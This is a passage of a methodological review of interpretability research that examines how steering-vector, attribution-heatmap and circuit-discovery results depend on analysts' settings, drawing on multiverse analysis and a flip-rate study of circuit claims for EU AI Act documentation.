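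Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the researcher wants to do. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Similarly, a researcher who only wants to predict or control a model can accept any of the tied circuits. Someone who claims to have found *the* algorithm can't accept just any of them. *Dead Salmons* points out that even if a network does implement one true algorithm, researchers still need evidence that singles it out.

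### Adding what the outputs cannot show

In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath make a similar argument about steering. Let h be the activation at one layer, with d entries, and let o be the model's logits, one for each of the V tokens in its vocabulary. The Jacobian J is the table of gradients with V rows and d columns, in which each entry gives the rate at which one logit changes with one entry of h. For a small push,

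o(h + αv) ≈ o(h) + αJv

If Ju = 0 for some vector u, then J(v + u) = Jv + Ju = Jv, so to this approximation, steering with v + u makes the same change to the logits as steering with v. For example, if J keeps only the first two of three coordinates, the vectors (1, 2, 0) and (1, 2, 100) have the same effect. The vectors that J sends to zero form its null space, which has d − rank(J) dimensions. If it has at least one dimension, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent.

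Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B with five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random vectors orthogonal to v and compared the trait scores of the resulting texts. The mean effect sizes were about 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations, below the conventional threshold of 0.2 for a small effect. In another comparison, two vectors with a cosine similarity of −0.54 had similar effects. They conclude that behaviour alone cannot show that a vector represents a concept.

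The conclusion may well be right, but the argument has a gap. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 and activations of about 4,000 entries, J has far more rows than columns, so its rank can be as high as d, in which case only the zero vector has no effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge this but reply that the effective rank is much lower, meaning that J shrinks most directions almost to nothing. But a small effect grows with the size of the addition, so this gives only approximate equivalence, and only for small enough additions. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and u would need to have almost no effect on any of them.

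They recorded activations on 200 prompts and treated directions with almost no variation as inert, rather than measuring the null space of J. This left 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen. If they recorded one activation per prompt, as their setup suggests, the data could span at most 200 dimensions, however many the network uses. A direction that rarely varies may also still affect the output when someone changes the activation along it. They concede that they have not shown that the low-variation directions coincide with the null space of J.

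The additions in the main test were also very small, with a length of 1. For comparison, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports an average length of 16.4 for function vectors, which steer a model towards a task, in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 to one of length 16.4 turns it by 3.5 degrees and lengthens it by 0.2%. Almost any theory predicts that so small a change will make little difference. The vectors for the five traits may be longer or shorter than 16.4, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that lengths vary widely between datasets, depending on how far the differences between pairs cancel out.

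When Venkatesh and Kurapath made the orthogonal addition as long as v, it moved the next-token logits 54% to 105% as far as steering itself did. A typical orthogonal direction can therefore change the logits substantially, but by their account it doesn't push the trait in a consistent direction.

Steering may also have barely changed the trait scores. Another version of the paper, *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, reports that orthogonal vectors achieved 95% to 100% of the original vector's efficacy, even when v was left out altogether. Taken literally, this means a random direction makes text formal about as well as the formality vector does. Raj, by contrast, found that random directions of the same length did almost nothing. If efficacy here means the raw score, a vector could have high efficacy without changing the score. For example, if the formality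 score is 0.50 without steering, 0.52 with v and 0.50 with a random vector, the random vector has 96% of v's efficacy despite having no effect.

Weak steering would also explain the pair with a cosine of −0.54. One of the two vectors is a principal component, whose sign is arbitrary, so the cosine could as easily have been 0.54. But if the researchers added it with the reported sign, it had a component in the opposite direction to the other vector, and similar effects are hard to explain unless both effects were small. However, some effect sizes for truthfulness and agreeableness reached about 0.7. The paper attributes these to noisy classifiers, although noise normally makes this measure smaller because it increases the standard deviation in the denominator.

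Despite these objections, the argument holds when researchers judge steering by a single number, such as an average formality score, as they usually do. The gradient g of that score is one vector, so to a first approximation, adding any u with g·u = 0 leaves the score unchanged. In Llama, such vectors span 4,095 of the 4,096 dimensions, even if J has full rank. One score therefore cannot identify a direction, though measuring fluency, side effects or the logits themselves would rule out many of the candidates. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (the conference version) provides independent evidence that different vectors can steer toward the same behavior. It compared vectors made with seven types of prompt. All seven types shifted behavior as intended on average, and none was clearly best, yet the vectors often pointed in different directions.

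### Possible answers and reported answers

A setting can thus decide which of several equally good answers a researcher reports, but it may not always do so. Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits by listing every one, whereas a circuit-finding method returns only one, and it might return the same one under every reasonable threshold and seed. Two settings can also give different answers because one of them is worse. To find out how much published conclusions depend on such choices, researchers have to rerun the analysis with different settings.

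## Experiments that change one setting at a time

The simplest way to find out whether a result depends on a setting is to change that setting and nothing else. This takes one run for the starting specification and one more for each alternative value of each setting. For the feature visualization grid with 1,080 specifications, that makes 15 runs.

If changing one setting changes the result, that setting matters, at least when the other settings have their current values. The researcher learns less from an unchanged result, because the setting may still matter when the others have different values. Suppose a steering vector changes 20% of a model's responses when applied at layer 10 with a coefficient of 1. Moving it to layer 20 still changes 20%, as does raising the coefficient to 4 at layer 10. The researcher might conclude that neither setting matters, even if using layer 20 and a coefficient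 of 4 together would have changed 80% of responses.

A change in the result also doesn't show which value of the setting is right. For example, researchers cannot use Thompson and colleagues' sweep of fluency penalties to decide how much fluency to require. The random seed is easier to choose because runs with different seeds have the same target, so the run with the highest activation did best.

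### Heatmaps of the same photograph

In 2020, Bansal and colleagues ran what they describe as the first systematic study of how an attribution method's settings change its heatmaps. They used 1,735 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and four classifiers that all labelled these photographs correctly. The classifiers were the standard GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 and a "robust" version of each, trained to ignore small pixel changes designed to cause errors. The seven attribution methods were plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients, occlusion with a sliding patch, LIME and Meaningful Perturbation.

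One example is a photograph of a burning match. Rerunning LIME with a new seed gave a different explanation. With occlusion, a larger patch enlarged the area of positive evidence around the flame. With Meaningful Perturbation, a larger blur radius scattered the highlighted pixels.

One experiment compared SmoothGrad's default of 50 noisy copies with 100, 200, 500 and 800. The heatmaps looked much the same, but their pixel values changed. Between 50 and 800 copies, the change was over five times as large for ResNet-50 as for its robust version. These changes come from sampling error, which is a quarter as large with 800 copies as with 50. The heatmaps were also highly sensitive to the amount of noise, σ, and adding copies does not reduce that sensitivity.

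For Meaningful Perturbation, they compared the default of 300 iterations with 10, 150 and 450, and the default blur radius of 10 with 5 and 30. The heatmaps for ResNet-50 changed a great deal. But few researchers would stop after 10 iterations, and some of the measured sensitivity may come from interrupting the optimizer so early. How much a setting seems to matter depends on the range of values tested. This also applies to one of the study's main findings, that some settings caused up to ten times as much variation in accuracy scores as others.

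Bansal and colleagues had to approximate accuracy because nobody knew the correct heatmaps. They checked how well each heatmap located the main object, how quickly the class probability fell when they deleted the highest-scoring pixels, and how quickly it rose when they inserted those pixels into an empty image. The scores for individual photographs changed with the settings, but the averages over the dataset did not show this. For example, if a new setting lowers one photograph's score from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises another's from 0.5 to 0.9, the average stays at 0.7. A stable average may be enough for someone choosing a method for a large collection, but it should not satisfy a doctor who is looking at one scan.

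The robust classifiers gave steadier heatmaps when the settings changed and when the researchers added noise to the photograph. The rank correlation between gradients before and after adding noise was about 36 times as high for the robust networks as for the standard ones. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so the average for the standard networks must have been below 0.03. Some of the instability therefore comes from the network rather than the attribution method. However, robust training lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 18 to 19 percentage points, and a steady explanation of the robust network doesn't explain the standard one.

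Smoothing also made the heatmaps of different networks look more alike. As the number of SmoothGrad copies rose, the heatmaps for ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the plain gradients of the robust version. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals on the way back through the network, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377. Bansal and colleagues warn that viewers could wrongly conclude that the two networks work in the same way. But the networks may in fact rely on similar parts of the photograph, and noise may have hidden this. Changing the number of copies cannot show which explanation is right without a known correct heatmap.

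GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 date from 2014 and 2015, so these effects may be larger or smaller in current models. For language models, the clearest single-setting result so far comes from steering. Davarmanesh and colleagues changed only which token they read and got very different success rates.

### One vector, many inputs

A steering vector can also affect different inputs differently while every setting stays fixed. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, examined this with 40 multiple-choice datasets and two models, Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each input, they subtracted the other answer's logit from the desired answer's logit at seven steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5, then fitted a straight line to the differences. The line's slope, which they call steerability, is how much the difference increases when the coefficient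 rises by 1.

Slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the inputs, meaning the vector pushed the model the wrong way on those inputs. An average can make such a vector look moderately successful. For example, if half of the inputs have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1, the average is 0.5.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters A and B to keep them out of the vector, but the models were still easier to steer when the desired answer had one letter rather than the other, and the easier letter differed between datasets. In many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

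They also changed the prompt after making the vector, for example by adding a user instruction to suppress the behaviour. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt tended to work under the new one too, but less well on average, especially in Qwen. A researcher who tests a vector only under the prompt that produced it will therefore tend to overestimate how well it works elsewhere.

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looks for the cause of unreliable steering in the activations used to compute the vector. Two measurements predicted which behaviours could be steered reliably in Llama 2 7B: the cosine similarity between the individual activation differences and their average, and how cleanly the positive and negative examples separate along the vector. When the differences point in many directions, their average fits few of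 them well. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

That conclusion depends on having steered each behaviour at a suitable layer. Braun used one fixed layer. Tan and colleagues also used one layer for each model, layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for Qwen. They chose these after trying every layer and finding that the best one was "remarkably consistent" across datasets.

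### Searching for the layer and the coefficient together

When steering fails, the model may have no usable direction for the concept, or the researcher may have picked the wrong layer or coefficient. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that the main obstacle is usually the search. (Rank-1 steering means steering with a single vector.)

Researchers tried to steer three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B) towards each of 20 concepts, including apathy, a fixation on cooking and a habit of seeing everything in terms of supply and demand. Each steering vector was the average of 500 activation differences, one for each combination of five prompt pairs and 100 questions. Another language model judged the steered text, and each combination of layer and coefficient received a score from 0 to 100.

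The best coefficient depends on the layer, so each search varied both together. Each search had 50 trials, could select any layer and any of nine coefficients from 0.5 to 4.5, and ran with three random seeds. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers, so 50 trials test at most 7% of its 720 combinations. The search program uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. It found good settings more reliably than a regular grid with the same number of trials.

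Some concepts could be steered well across many neighbouring layers and coefficients, while for others a small change in either setting caused a steep drop. Results from a fixed setting can therefore mislead. Suppose one concept scores 70 at every layer from 12 to 30, while another scores 70 at layers 24 to 26 and 10 everywhere else. A study that fixes layer 15 would report scores of 70 and 10, and readers might conclude that the second concept has no steering direction. A study that fixes layer 25 would report that the two concepts are equally steerable. Neither study would show that the second concept requires a more precise choice of layer.

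Robertson and colleagues therefore object to the common practice of testing every concept at the same layer or few layers. Their results seem to contradict Tan and colleagues' finding of a consistent best layer, perhaps because the tests had different formats. Tan and colleagues always asked for a letter or a yes or no, and read the vector from that answer token. If a model computes its answer at about the same depth whatever the topic, one layer will suit most datasets. Robertson and colleagues judged free text, in which concepts such as apathy and cooking may depend on quite different layers. This explanation is only a guess, since the two groups also used different models and concepts.

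Robertson and colleagues also tried to shorten the search. At each layer, they took the 500 differences at the last token of the prompt and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. Layers with a high average were much more likely to steer well at some coefficient. Searching only the 15 best layers by this measure cut the average number of trials needed to reach 95% of the best score from 13.7 to 8.2. Because the best score comes from the same run, a search that never found a good setting could still look fast. This seems to have been rare, since the final scores changed by only 0.16 points on average. But the restriction noticeably hurt 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by as much as 10.8 points.

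To explain why some searches are harder, they compared the agreement among differences that share a question, γ, with the agreement among all differences, A. They call the ratio G = γ/A the concept's granularity. If γ and A are both 0.8, G is 1, and one direction works for all questions. If γ is 0.8 but A is only 0.4, G is 2. Different prompts then give similar directions for any one question, but the direction changes from question to question, so the average vector is a compromise. Higher granularity went with longer searches (a correlation of 0.44) and lower best scores (−0.46). Correlations of this size account for only about a fifth of the variation in search length or best score.

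The best of 50 scores is also partly due to luck. If all 50 settings were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 7 points too high on average. Testing the settings again on new questions would show how much of the advantage is real.

### Choosing layers before steering

A researcher can avoid much of this search by ranking the layers before steering at any of them. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, rank them with the separability measure from Braun's work. They project each training activation onto the steering vector, which gives one number per example, and compute

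d′ = |mean⁺ − mean⁻| / √(½(var⁺ + var⁻))

where the plus and minus signs refer to the examples with and without the behaviour. They scale the projections so that the two means lie at +1 and −1. The numerator is then always 2, and only the spread matters. If both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4, and if it is 1, d′ is 2. The calculation reuses the activations that produced the vector, so it requires no further runs of the model.

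One study tested five behaviours (sycophancy, hallucination, a preference for short-term rewards, a survival instinct, and corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction) in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3.5 9B. A full sweep covered 22 layers and 5 strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. The alternative, steering only at the three layers with the highest d′, takes 15 runs. The researchers chose settings on one set of questions and measured accuracy on another.

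In multiple choice, the best of the three layers recovered a median of 97% of the improvement that the best layer in the full sweep achieved. The single highest-ranked layer recovered 83%. In 5 of the 15 combinations of behaviour and model, however, the best of the three recovered 75% or less. For hallucination in Gemma, it raised the share of answers that showed the behaviour from 32% to 76%, but the full sweep reached 96%. For sycophancy in Llama, it lowered the share from 86% to 82%, while the best layer in the sweep raised it to 88%. With 50 test questions, those sycophancy changes are two answers and one answer. The full sweep stopped at layer 31, but Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, so for that model the "best" layer means the best of the 22 tested.

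Hundia and colleagues then moved to free text. They instructed each model to show a behaviour or its opposite, and made vectors from the resulting responses. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the steered text. They excluded any setting at which four or more of the 32 responses were not fluent. How well the ranking worked depended on where they had read the activations:

| Task | Activation read | Median recovered by the top layer | Median recovered by the best of three |
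|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text | Average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text | Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text | Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

The last token of the response was the weakest choice, and Qwen had the worst results with it. The three layers raised Qwen's sycophancy score from 0.39 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, but another layer reached 0.84. The other choices also failed in some cases. With averaging over the response, the three layers raised Llama's survival instinct score from 0.23 to 0.50, while the best layer reached 0.76.

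The same results extend Robertson and colleagues' argument from layers to tokens. With vectors from the average over the response, a full sweep raised Qwen's survival-instinct score only from 0.39 to 0.45. A researcher who had tried all 22 layers and five strengths could reasonably have called the behaviour unsteerable. With vectors from the last token before the response, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.99. Searching thoroughly over two settings gave the wrong answer because a third had an unsuitable value. (The instruction to show the behaviour was also present when they read that token, but not when they averaged over the response, so the token may not be the whole explanation.)

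Hundia and colleagues also tested whether the projection could be used to judge if steering had worked on a particular output. In multiple choice, its sign predicted this almost perfectly for the three behaviours with a high d′ but was nearly useless for the other two. In free text, the results were inconsistent across behaviours, models and reading positions. They warn that conclusions from single-token answers may not apply to longer text.

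Ranking layers by d′ is fast and does not depend on how the steered model behaves, so a researcher who commits to the top three layers cannot pick a layer because it gave a pleasing result. The researcher still has some freedom in choosing the ranking measure, the number of layers and the token.

### When the best layer moves

Even within one small model, the best layer can depend on what the researcher is looking for. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained versions of OLMo 2 1B to have harmless quirks. One family of models favours Italian food whenever food comes up, and another mentions submarines in any military context. For each model, they averaged the difference between its activations before and after the training, and added this vector while the model answered unrelated prompts. A language model that had not been told the quirk then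 tried to guess it from the outputs.

Steering revealed the Italian food quirk considerably better at layer 7, the middle of the network, than at layers 14 and 15, but the later layers worked better for the submarine quirk. In their main comparison, Szablewski and colleagues report the highest score from the three layers. This is a fair way to measure what the method can achieve, but an auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't compute these scores to choose a layer.

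They also varied the coefficient informally. Normally they gave each model the largest coefficient that left its text coherent. When they gave every model in a family the smallest of these values, the high scores tended to fall. When they used the largest, the low scores did not rise, so weak steering probably does not explain why some models' quirks were hard to find.

The method of making and applying the vector can also change which layer looks best. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, tuned five methods separately for each target. They searched every second layer in the middle part of the network and, for methods that add a vector, whole-number coefficients from −3 to 3. For Llama 3.1 8B, they selected these layers:

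| Method | Claims without any source | Claims that contradict the given text | Explicit bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE: resets activations along the mean difference to a baseline | 24 | 10 | 18 |
| CAA: adds the mean difference from multiple-choice pairs | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| DIM: removes the mean-difference direction | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| LAT: adds principal components at several layers | 8 | 10 | 8 |
| PCA: adds a principal component at one layer | 14 | 14 | 12 |

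Siu and colleagues conclude that there is "not much agreement among methods". For claims without a source, the chosen layers range from the first they searched to the last, but for claims that contradict the given text, all five are between layers 10 and 14. These comparisons change more than one setting, since the methods differ in their prompts, how they compute the direction and where they apply it.

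Some of the disagreement may also be noise, because a search returns a best layer even when steering has no effect at any layer. In Llama, only CAA and PCA clearly reduced claims without any source, and they selected neighbouring candidates, layers 16 and 14, with the same coefficient of 2. The selection was erratic in Qwen 2.5 7B, where Siu and colleagues found this kind of hallucination essentially unsteerable. They normally discarded settings that changed the model's predictions on ordinary prompts too much. The search for CAA selected layer 21 and a coefficient of 2 with that filter, but layer 9 and a coefficient of −3, which pushes in the opposite direction, without it. The two settings scored 14.0% and 13.5% on 200 validation questions, a difference of one answer.

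## Experiments that change many settings together

A researcher can run a multiverse analysis to see how settings act in combination. This means listing the defensible options for every decision, running every sensible combination (or a random sample of them), and reporting all the results.

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016), in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, demonstrated the idea on data from Durante, Rae and Griskevicius. The original paper had reported that single women were less religious during the fertile part of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious. The researchers had to decide which days counted as fertile, who counted as single and whom to exclude. For the first of two studies, Steegen and colleagues found 120 consistent combinations of these choices. The original combination gave p = 0.012, but only 7 of the 120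 gave a p-value below 0.05. For the second study, 88 of 210 did. The effect mostly disappeared when the analysis counted women who were "dating or involved with only one partner" as being in a relationship.

In *Specification Curve* (2015 draft, published 2020), Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson added a way to display and test such results. A specification curve plots the estimates from lowest to highest and marks below each one the options that produced it. Their example is a claim by Jung and colleagues that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. Across 1,728 reasonable specifications, the estimates ranged from one fewer death to twelve more. Most were in the predicted direction, but only 37 of those were statistically significant, about the average number that chance alone would produce.

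The 1,728 specifications all use the same hurricanes, so they aren't independent tests. Simonsohn and colleagues shuffle the names among the hurricanes, which breaks any real link between name and deaths, and then recompute the whole curve. They repeat this many times to estimate how often a curve as extreme as the real one arises by chance. The specifications in each shuffled curve also share the same hurricanes, so the comparison allows for the correlation between them.

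The answer still depends on which specifications go into the grid. Short and colleagues distinguish defensible specifications, each of which a reviewer would accept on its own, from equivalent ones, which can reasonably replace one another. The distinction matters for circuits because changing a setting can also change the question being asked.

### One circuit, several tests

Researchers have done most of their crossed experiments on circuits, often on a single behaviour, the indirect-object task. In this task, a language model should complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Wang and colleagues published a hand-built circuit for it in GPT-2 small in 2023.

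To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers replace the activations outside it and compute how much of the full model's logit difference between the two names remains. The original score was 87%. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. They replaced whole components or single edges, using average activations or activations from another prompt, either at every token position or only at those the circuit leaves out. Depending on the combination, the score could fall below 0%, meaning the circuit prefers the wrong name, or rise above 100%, meaning it prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Replacing edges at specific positions best matches Wang and colleagues' claims about the circuit, and the median score with that test was well over 100%.

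The score also depended on whether the researcher averaged across prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging the logit differences first gives 2.5 for both, so the circuit recovers 100%. Computing a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the real data, where some single prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

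Miller and colleagues do not regard all of this variation as error. If the researcher replaces activations with zeros, the circuit must also determine that the next word should be a name. If the researcher uses averages over similar prompts, that information stays in place, and the circuit only has to select the right name. A circuit can pass one test and fail the other because the two tasks differ. But the seven earlier papers they compared all used different procedures, so readers could not compare the scores directly.

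### Circuits from resampled data

Miller and colleagues mostly tested existing circuits. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, first released in October 2025, reran the search for circuits. They treat a circuit as an estimate that can vary with the sample of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often close to half the mean effect, even when they measured each effect exactly. When they used the fast gradient estimate, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

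They then drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling prompts with replacement, and used each one to search for a circuit. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them. Across three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B), the average was 0.56, equivalent to two 100-edge circuits sharing 72 edges. The average was about 0.8 when they paraphrased the prompts or generated new ones. The paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks, so these averages are not strictly comparable.

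Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-tuned Llama, Méloux and colleagues compared seven configurations that differed in how they estimated the effects of edges, combined those effects across prompts and replaced activations. On the indirect-object task, one circuit had nine edges, only one of which was also in the six-edge median circuit. But all seven circuits on this task were tiny and explained the model poorly, disagreeing with it on 69% to 82% of prompts, so it is not surprising that they differed from one another.

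A second task, in which the model has to name a year later than the one in the prompt, gives better evidence. Six of the seven circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts. But one of those six had 10 edges and shared only three of them with the median circuit, which had 28. Their error rates were too similar to justify choosing one over the other.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability does not prove non-identifiability, because better estimates or more data might reduce it. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) supports this. It introduces a different way of scoring edges, and its circuits overlapped as much as or more than those from a standard gradient method, with comparable faithfulness. It also searches separately for each sentence template, on the grounds that different templates activate different circuits. Pooling the templates would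 combine several circuits that may each be stable into one unstable circuit.

### From circuits to claims

Two circuits may share few edges and still both support the statement that a behaviour depends on the late layers. Because low overlap does not show whether the conclusion would change, Mahale compared the statements that the circuits supported.

Suppose that N specifications each lead to one claim, and that n_c of them lead to claim c. The flip rate is the probability that two different specifications, drawn at random, give different claims:

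F = 1 − Σ_c n_c(n_c − 1) / [N(N − 1)]

The modal share is the proportion of specifications that yield the most common claim. Suppose six of ten specifications yield claim A, three yield claim B and one yields claim C. The modal share is then 6/10 = 0.60. The ten specifications form 45 pairs. Both specifications yield A in 15 pairs and B in 3, and the claims differ in the other 27, so the flip rate is 27/45, which also happens to be 0.60.

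The flip rate counts all disagreements equally. If the researcher treats "layers 1 to 4" and "layers 2 to 5" as different claims, a disagreement between them counts as much as one between "early" and "late". The researcher must therefore also choose how finely to divide the claims, and a coarser division can lower the flip rate but cannot raise it.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation on how a system reaches its decisions. This led Mahale to ask whether two competent analysts would file the same statement if they used the same tool on the same system with different defensible settings. Mahale tested this on a small research model, GPT-2 small, using the indirect-object task, and did not examine documents that anyone had filed.

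The grid crossed the seven choices listed under attribution to internal components, from the edge-scoring method to the random seed, using the software library that Miller and colleagues released. One of the seven scoring methods would not run on the library's standard task, which reduced the grid from 18,480 specifications to 15,840. A fixed program, not a language model, turned each circuit into a structured statement for Annex IV of the Act, which lists what the documentation must contain. Each statement covered the circuit's layers and size, among other things. Mahale preregistered the study by committing a timestamped plan to a public repository before the main run.

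Of the 15,840 specifications, 7,561 produced a claim. The flip rate was 73.2% (95% confidence interval 72.5% to 73.8%), and the most common claim made up 41.1% of the claims. Three or four equally common claims would give about the same flip rate. The differences were not trivial, since one of the two most common claims placed the behaviour in the early layers and the other placed it in the late layers. The median overlap between two circuits was 4%, the same as if two circuits of 100 edges each shared about eight edges.

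No single convention would remove this disagreement. The choice of metric had the most influence, but the flip rate was still 59.4% among specifications that used the same metric. Mahale proposes that a provider file a claim only if its modal share is at least 1 − α, where α is the disagreement the assessor will tolerate. The modal share was 41.1%, so the assessor would have to tolerate about 59% disagreement.

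### What circuit size does to the flip rate

Some of the disagreement is only about size. The statement includes the circuit's size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. If we compare only circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate falls to 27.5%. If we also remove size from the statement, the rate is 27.1%, which is still above Mahale's preregistered threshold.

For comparison, Mahale also ran random circuits of the same sizes through the program, and their flip rate was 42.3%. The breakdown by size is more informative than either average:

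| Edges | Specifications | Flip rate, discovered circuits | Flip rate, random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45% | 73% |
| 20 | 489 | 34% | 66% |
| 50 | 519 | 46% | 73% |
| 100 | 242 | 58% | 66% |
| 200 | 199 | 51% | 64% |
| 500 | 236 | 43% | 14% |
| 1,000 | 380 | 51% | 0% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57% | 0% |
| 5,000 | 625 | 0% | 0% |
| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

The 27.5% flip rate mostly reflects the first and last rows. Circuits of 10 edges make up 53% of same-size pairs, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of specifications. Another 36% are circuits of 10,000 edges, whose claims never differ. At every size from 10 to 2,000 edges, the flip rate is between 34% and 58%. An analyst who fixed the size at 1,000 edges should expect about half of all pairs to disagree, rather than the roughly one quarter that the overall rate suggests.

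The largest discovered circuits agree perfectly, but so do random circuits of that size, so their agreement is not reassuring. Large random selections of edges are spread over the layers in much the same way every time, which presumably leads the program to the same statement. Discovered circuits of up to 200 edges agree more than random ones, so the search does detect something about the model. Discovered circuits of 500 to 2,000 edges agree less than random ones, possibly because each search concentrates its edges in particular layers, and those layers vary with the settings.

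The 73.2% also describes only the specifications that remained after Mahale applied a rule fixed in advance, which discarded 52.3% of them for falling short of a threshold. The rule discarded more specifications under some metrics than under others, so the metrics that kept more specifications carry more weight in every pooled figure. Mahale reports this imbalance but doesn't adjust for it. A different rule could have raised or lowered the flip rate.

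Each of Mahale's options is defensible, but they are not necessarily interchangeable. By Miller and colleagues' reasoning, some of the flips occur because the circuits had to perform different tasks. This explanation helps a researcher who knows which task was meant, but it is less useful to a regulator who receives one statement and can't see which others the provider could have filed.

The study's largest limitation is that it covers one model and one task. Mahale has preregistered a smaller replication on Pythia-160m, an open research model with a different architecture, but as of the August 2026 paper the replication had not been run.

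### Different edges, same computation?

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) raise the more basic objection that two circuits can have different edges and still carry out the same computation. They used ACDC, a method that tests edges one at a time and removes each one whose removal changes the model's output by less than a threshold. If two edges carry the same signal, ACDC can remove whichever it tests first and must then keep the other. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), changing only the order in which ACDC visits the attention heads within each layer produced substantially different circuits at the same threshold.

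Makou and colleagues studied a copying task. After a sequence such as "A B C D", some unrelated words and then "A B C" again, the model should continue with "D". They sorted words into four bands by how often they occur in the training data, added a mixed condition, and extracted three circuits per condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in all. The circuits for different bands had different edges, and those for rare words were larger. A researcher could easily have concluded that the models use a separate mechanism to copy rare words.

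The functional tests suggested the opposite. Edges that ACDC had found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model but the smallest, the edges common to most bands alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between bands and found them interchangeable. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, using different components for each rule. The same procedure distinguished the two. It could still have missed effects on copying smaller than about one to three percentage points of accuracy.

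A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on how strict the test is. A lenient test keeps every outgoing connection of any component where a circuit edge starts, while a strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected. The lenient test raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, which makes an incomplete circuit look like a full explanation.

Mahale answers the objection by comparing what the circuits do on each prompt. If they all carried out one computation, they should get the same prompts right and the same prompts wrong. On average, two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

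κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015, so unrelated circuits with the same accuracy would have agreed almost as often. It stayed below 0.05 at every circuit size.

This counts against the idea that all 7,561 circuits behave identically, but it is weaker evidence about the accurate ones. Accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% across the circuit sizes. If accuracy here means preferring the right name to the wrong one, 51% is close to chance, and circuits that can't do the task will fail on different prompts. For the most accurate circuits, kappa depends on very few prompts. Suppose two circuits each get 98 out of 100 right. If they share neither of their two errors, kappa is about −0.02, and if they share one, it is 0.49. Low values across so many pairs do suggest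 that the accurate circuits make different errors. But they could still share a computation on the prompts that both get right, and fail elsewhere because of what the researcher put in place of the missing edges.

Mahale's figures also give the objection some support. The claims differed in 73% of pairs, while the circuits' verdicts differed on only 40% of prompts, so the claims seem to vary more than the behaviour. But this gap also depends on circuit size. Among circuits of equal size, it was smaller than the preregistered minimum of ten percentage points at six of the ten sizes, and negative at five of those six.

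The two papers may both be right, because they changed different settings. Makou and colleagues kept one search method and one threshold per model, and changed the prompts. Mahale changed the method, the metric and the replacement values. Circuits from one procedure could be interchangeable even if circuits from different procedures are not. The procedures may also differ in quality. In the larger Pythia models, Makou and colleagues found that circuits from EAP-IG, a gradient-based method, recovered 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, against 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. But a version of EAP-IG had the best average score on a public benchmark, so an analyst could defend choosing it. A multiverse analysis that includes both methods counts their disagreement as a flip, even where one of the circuits doesn't work.

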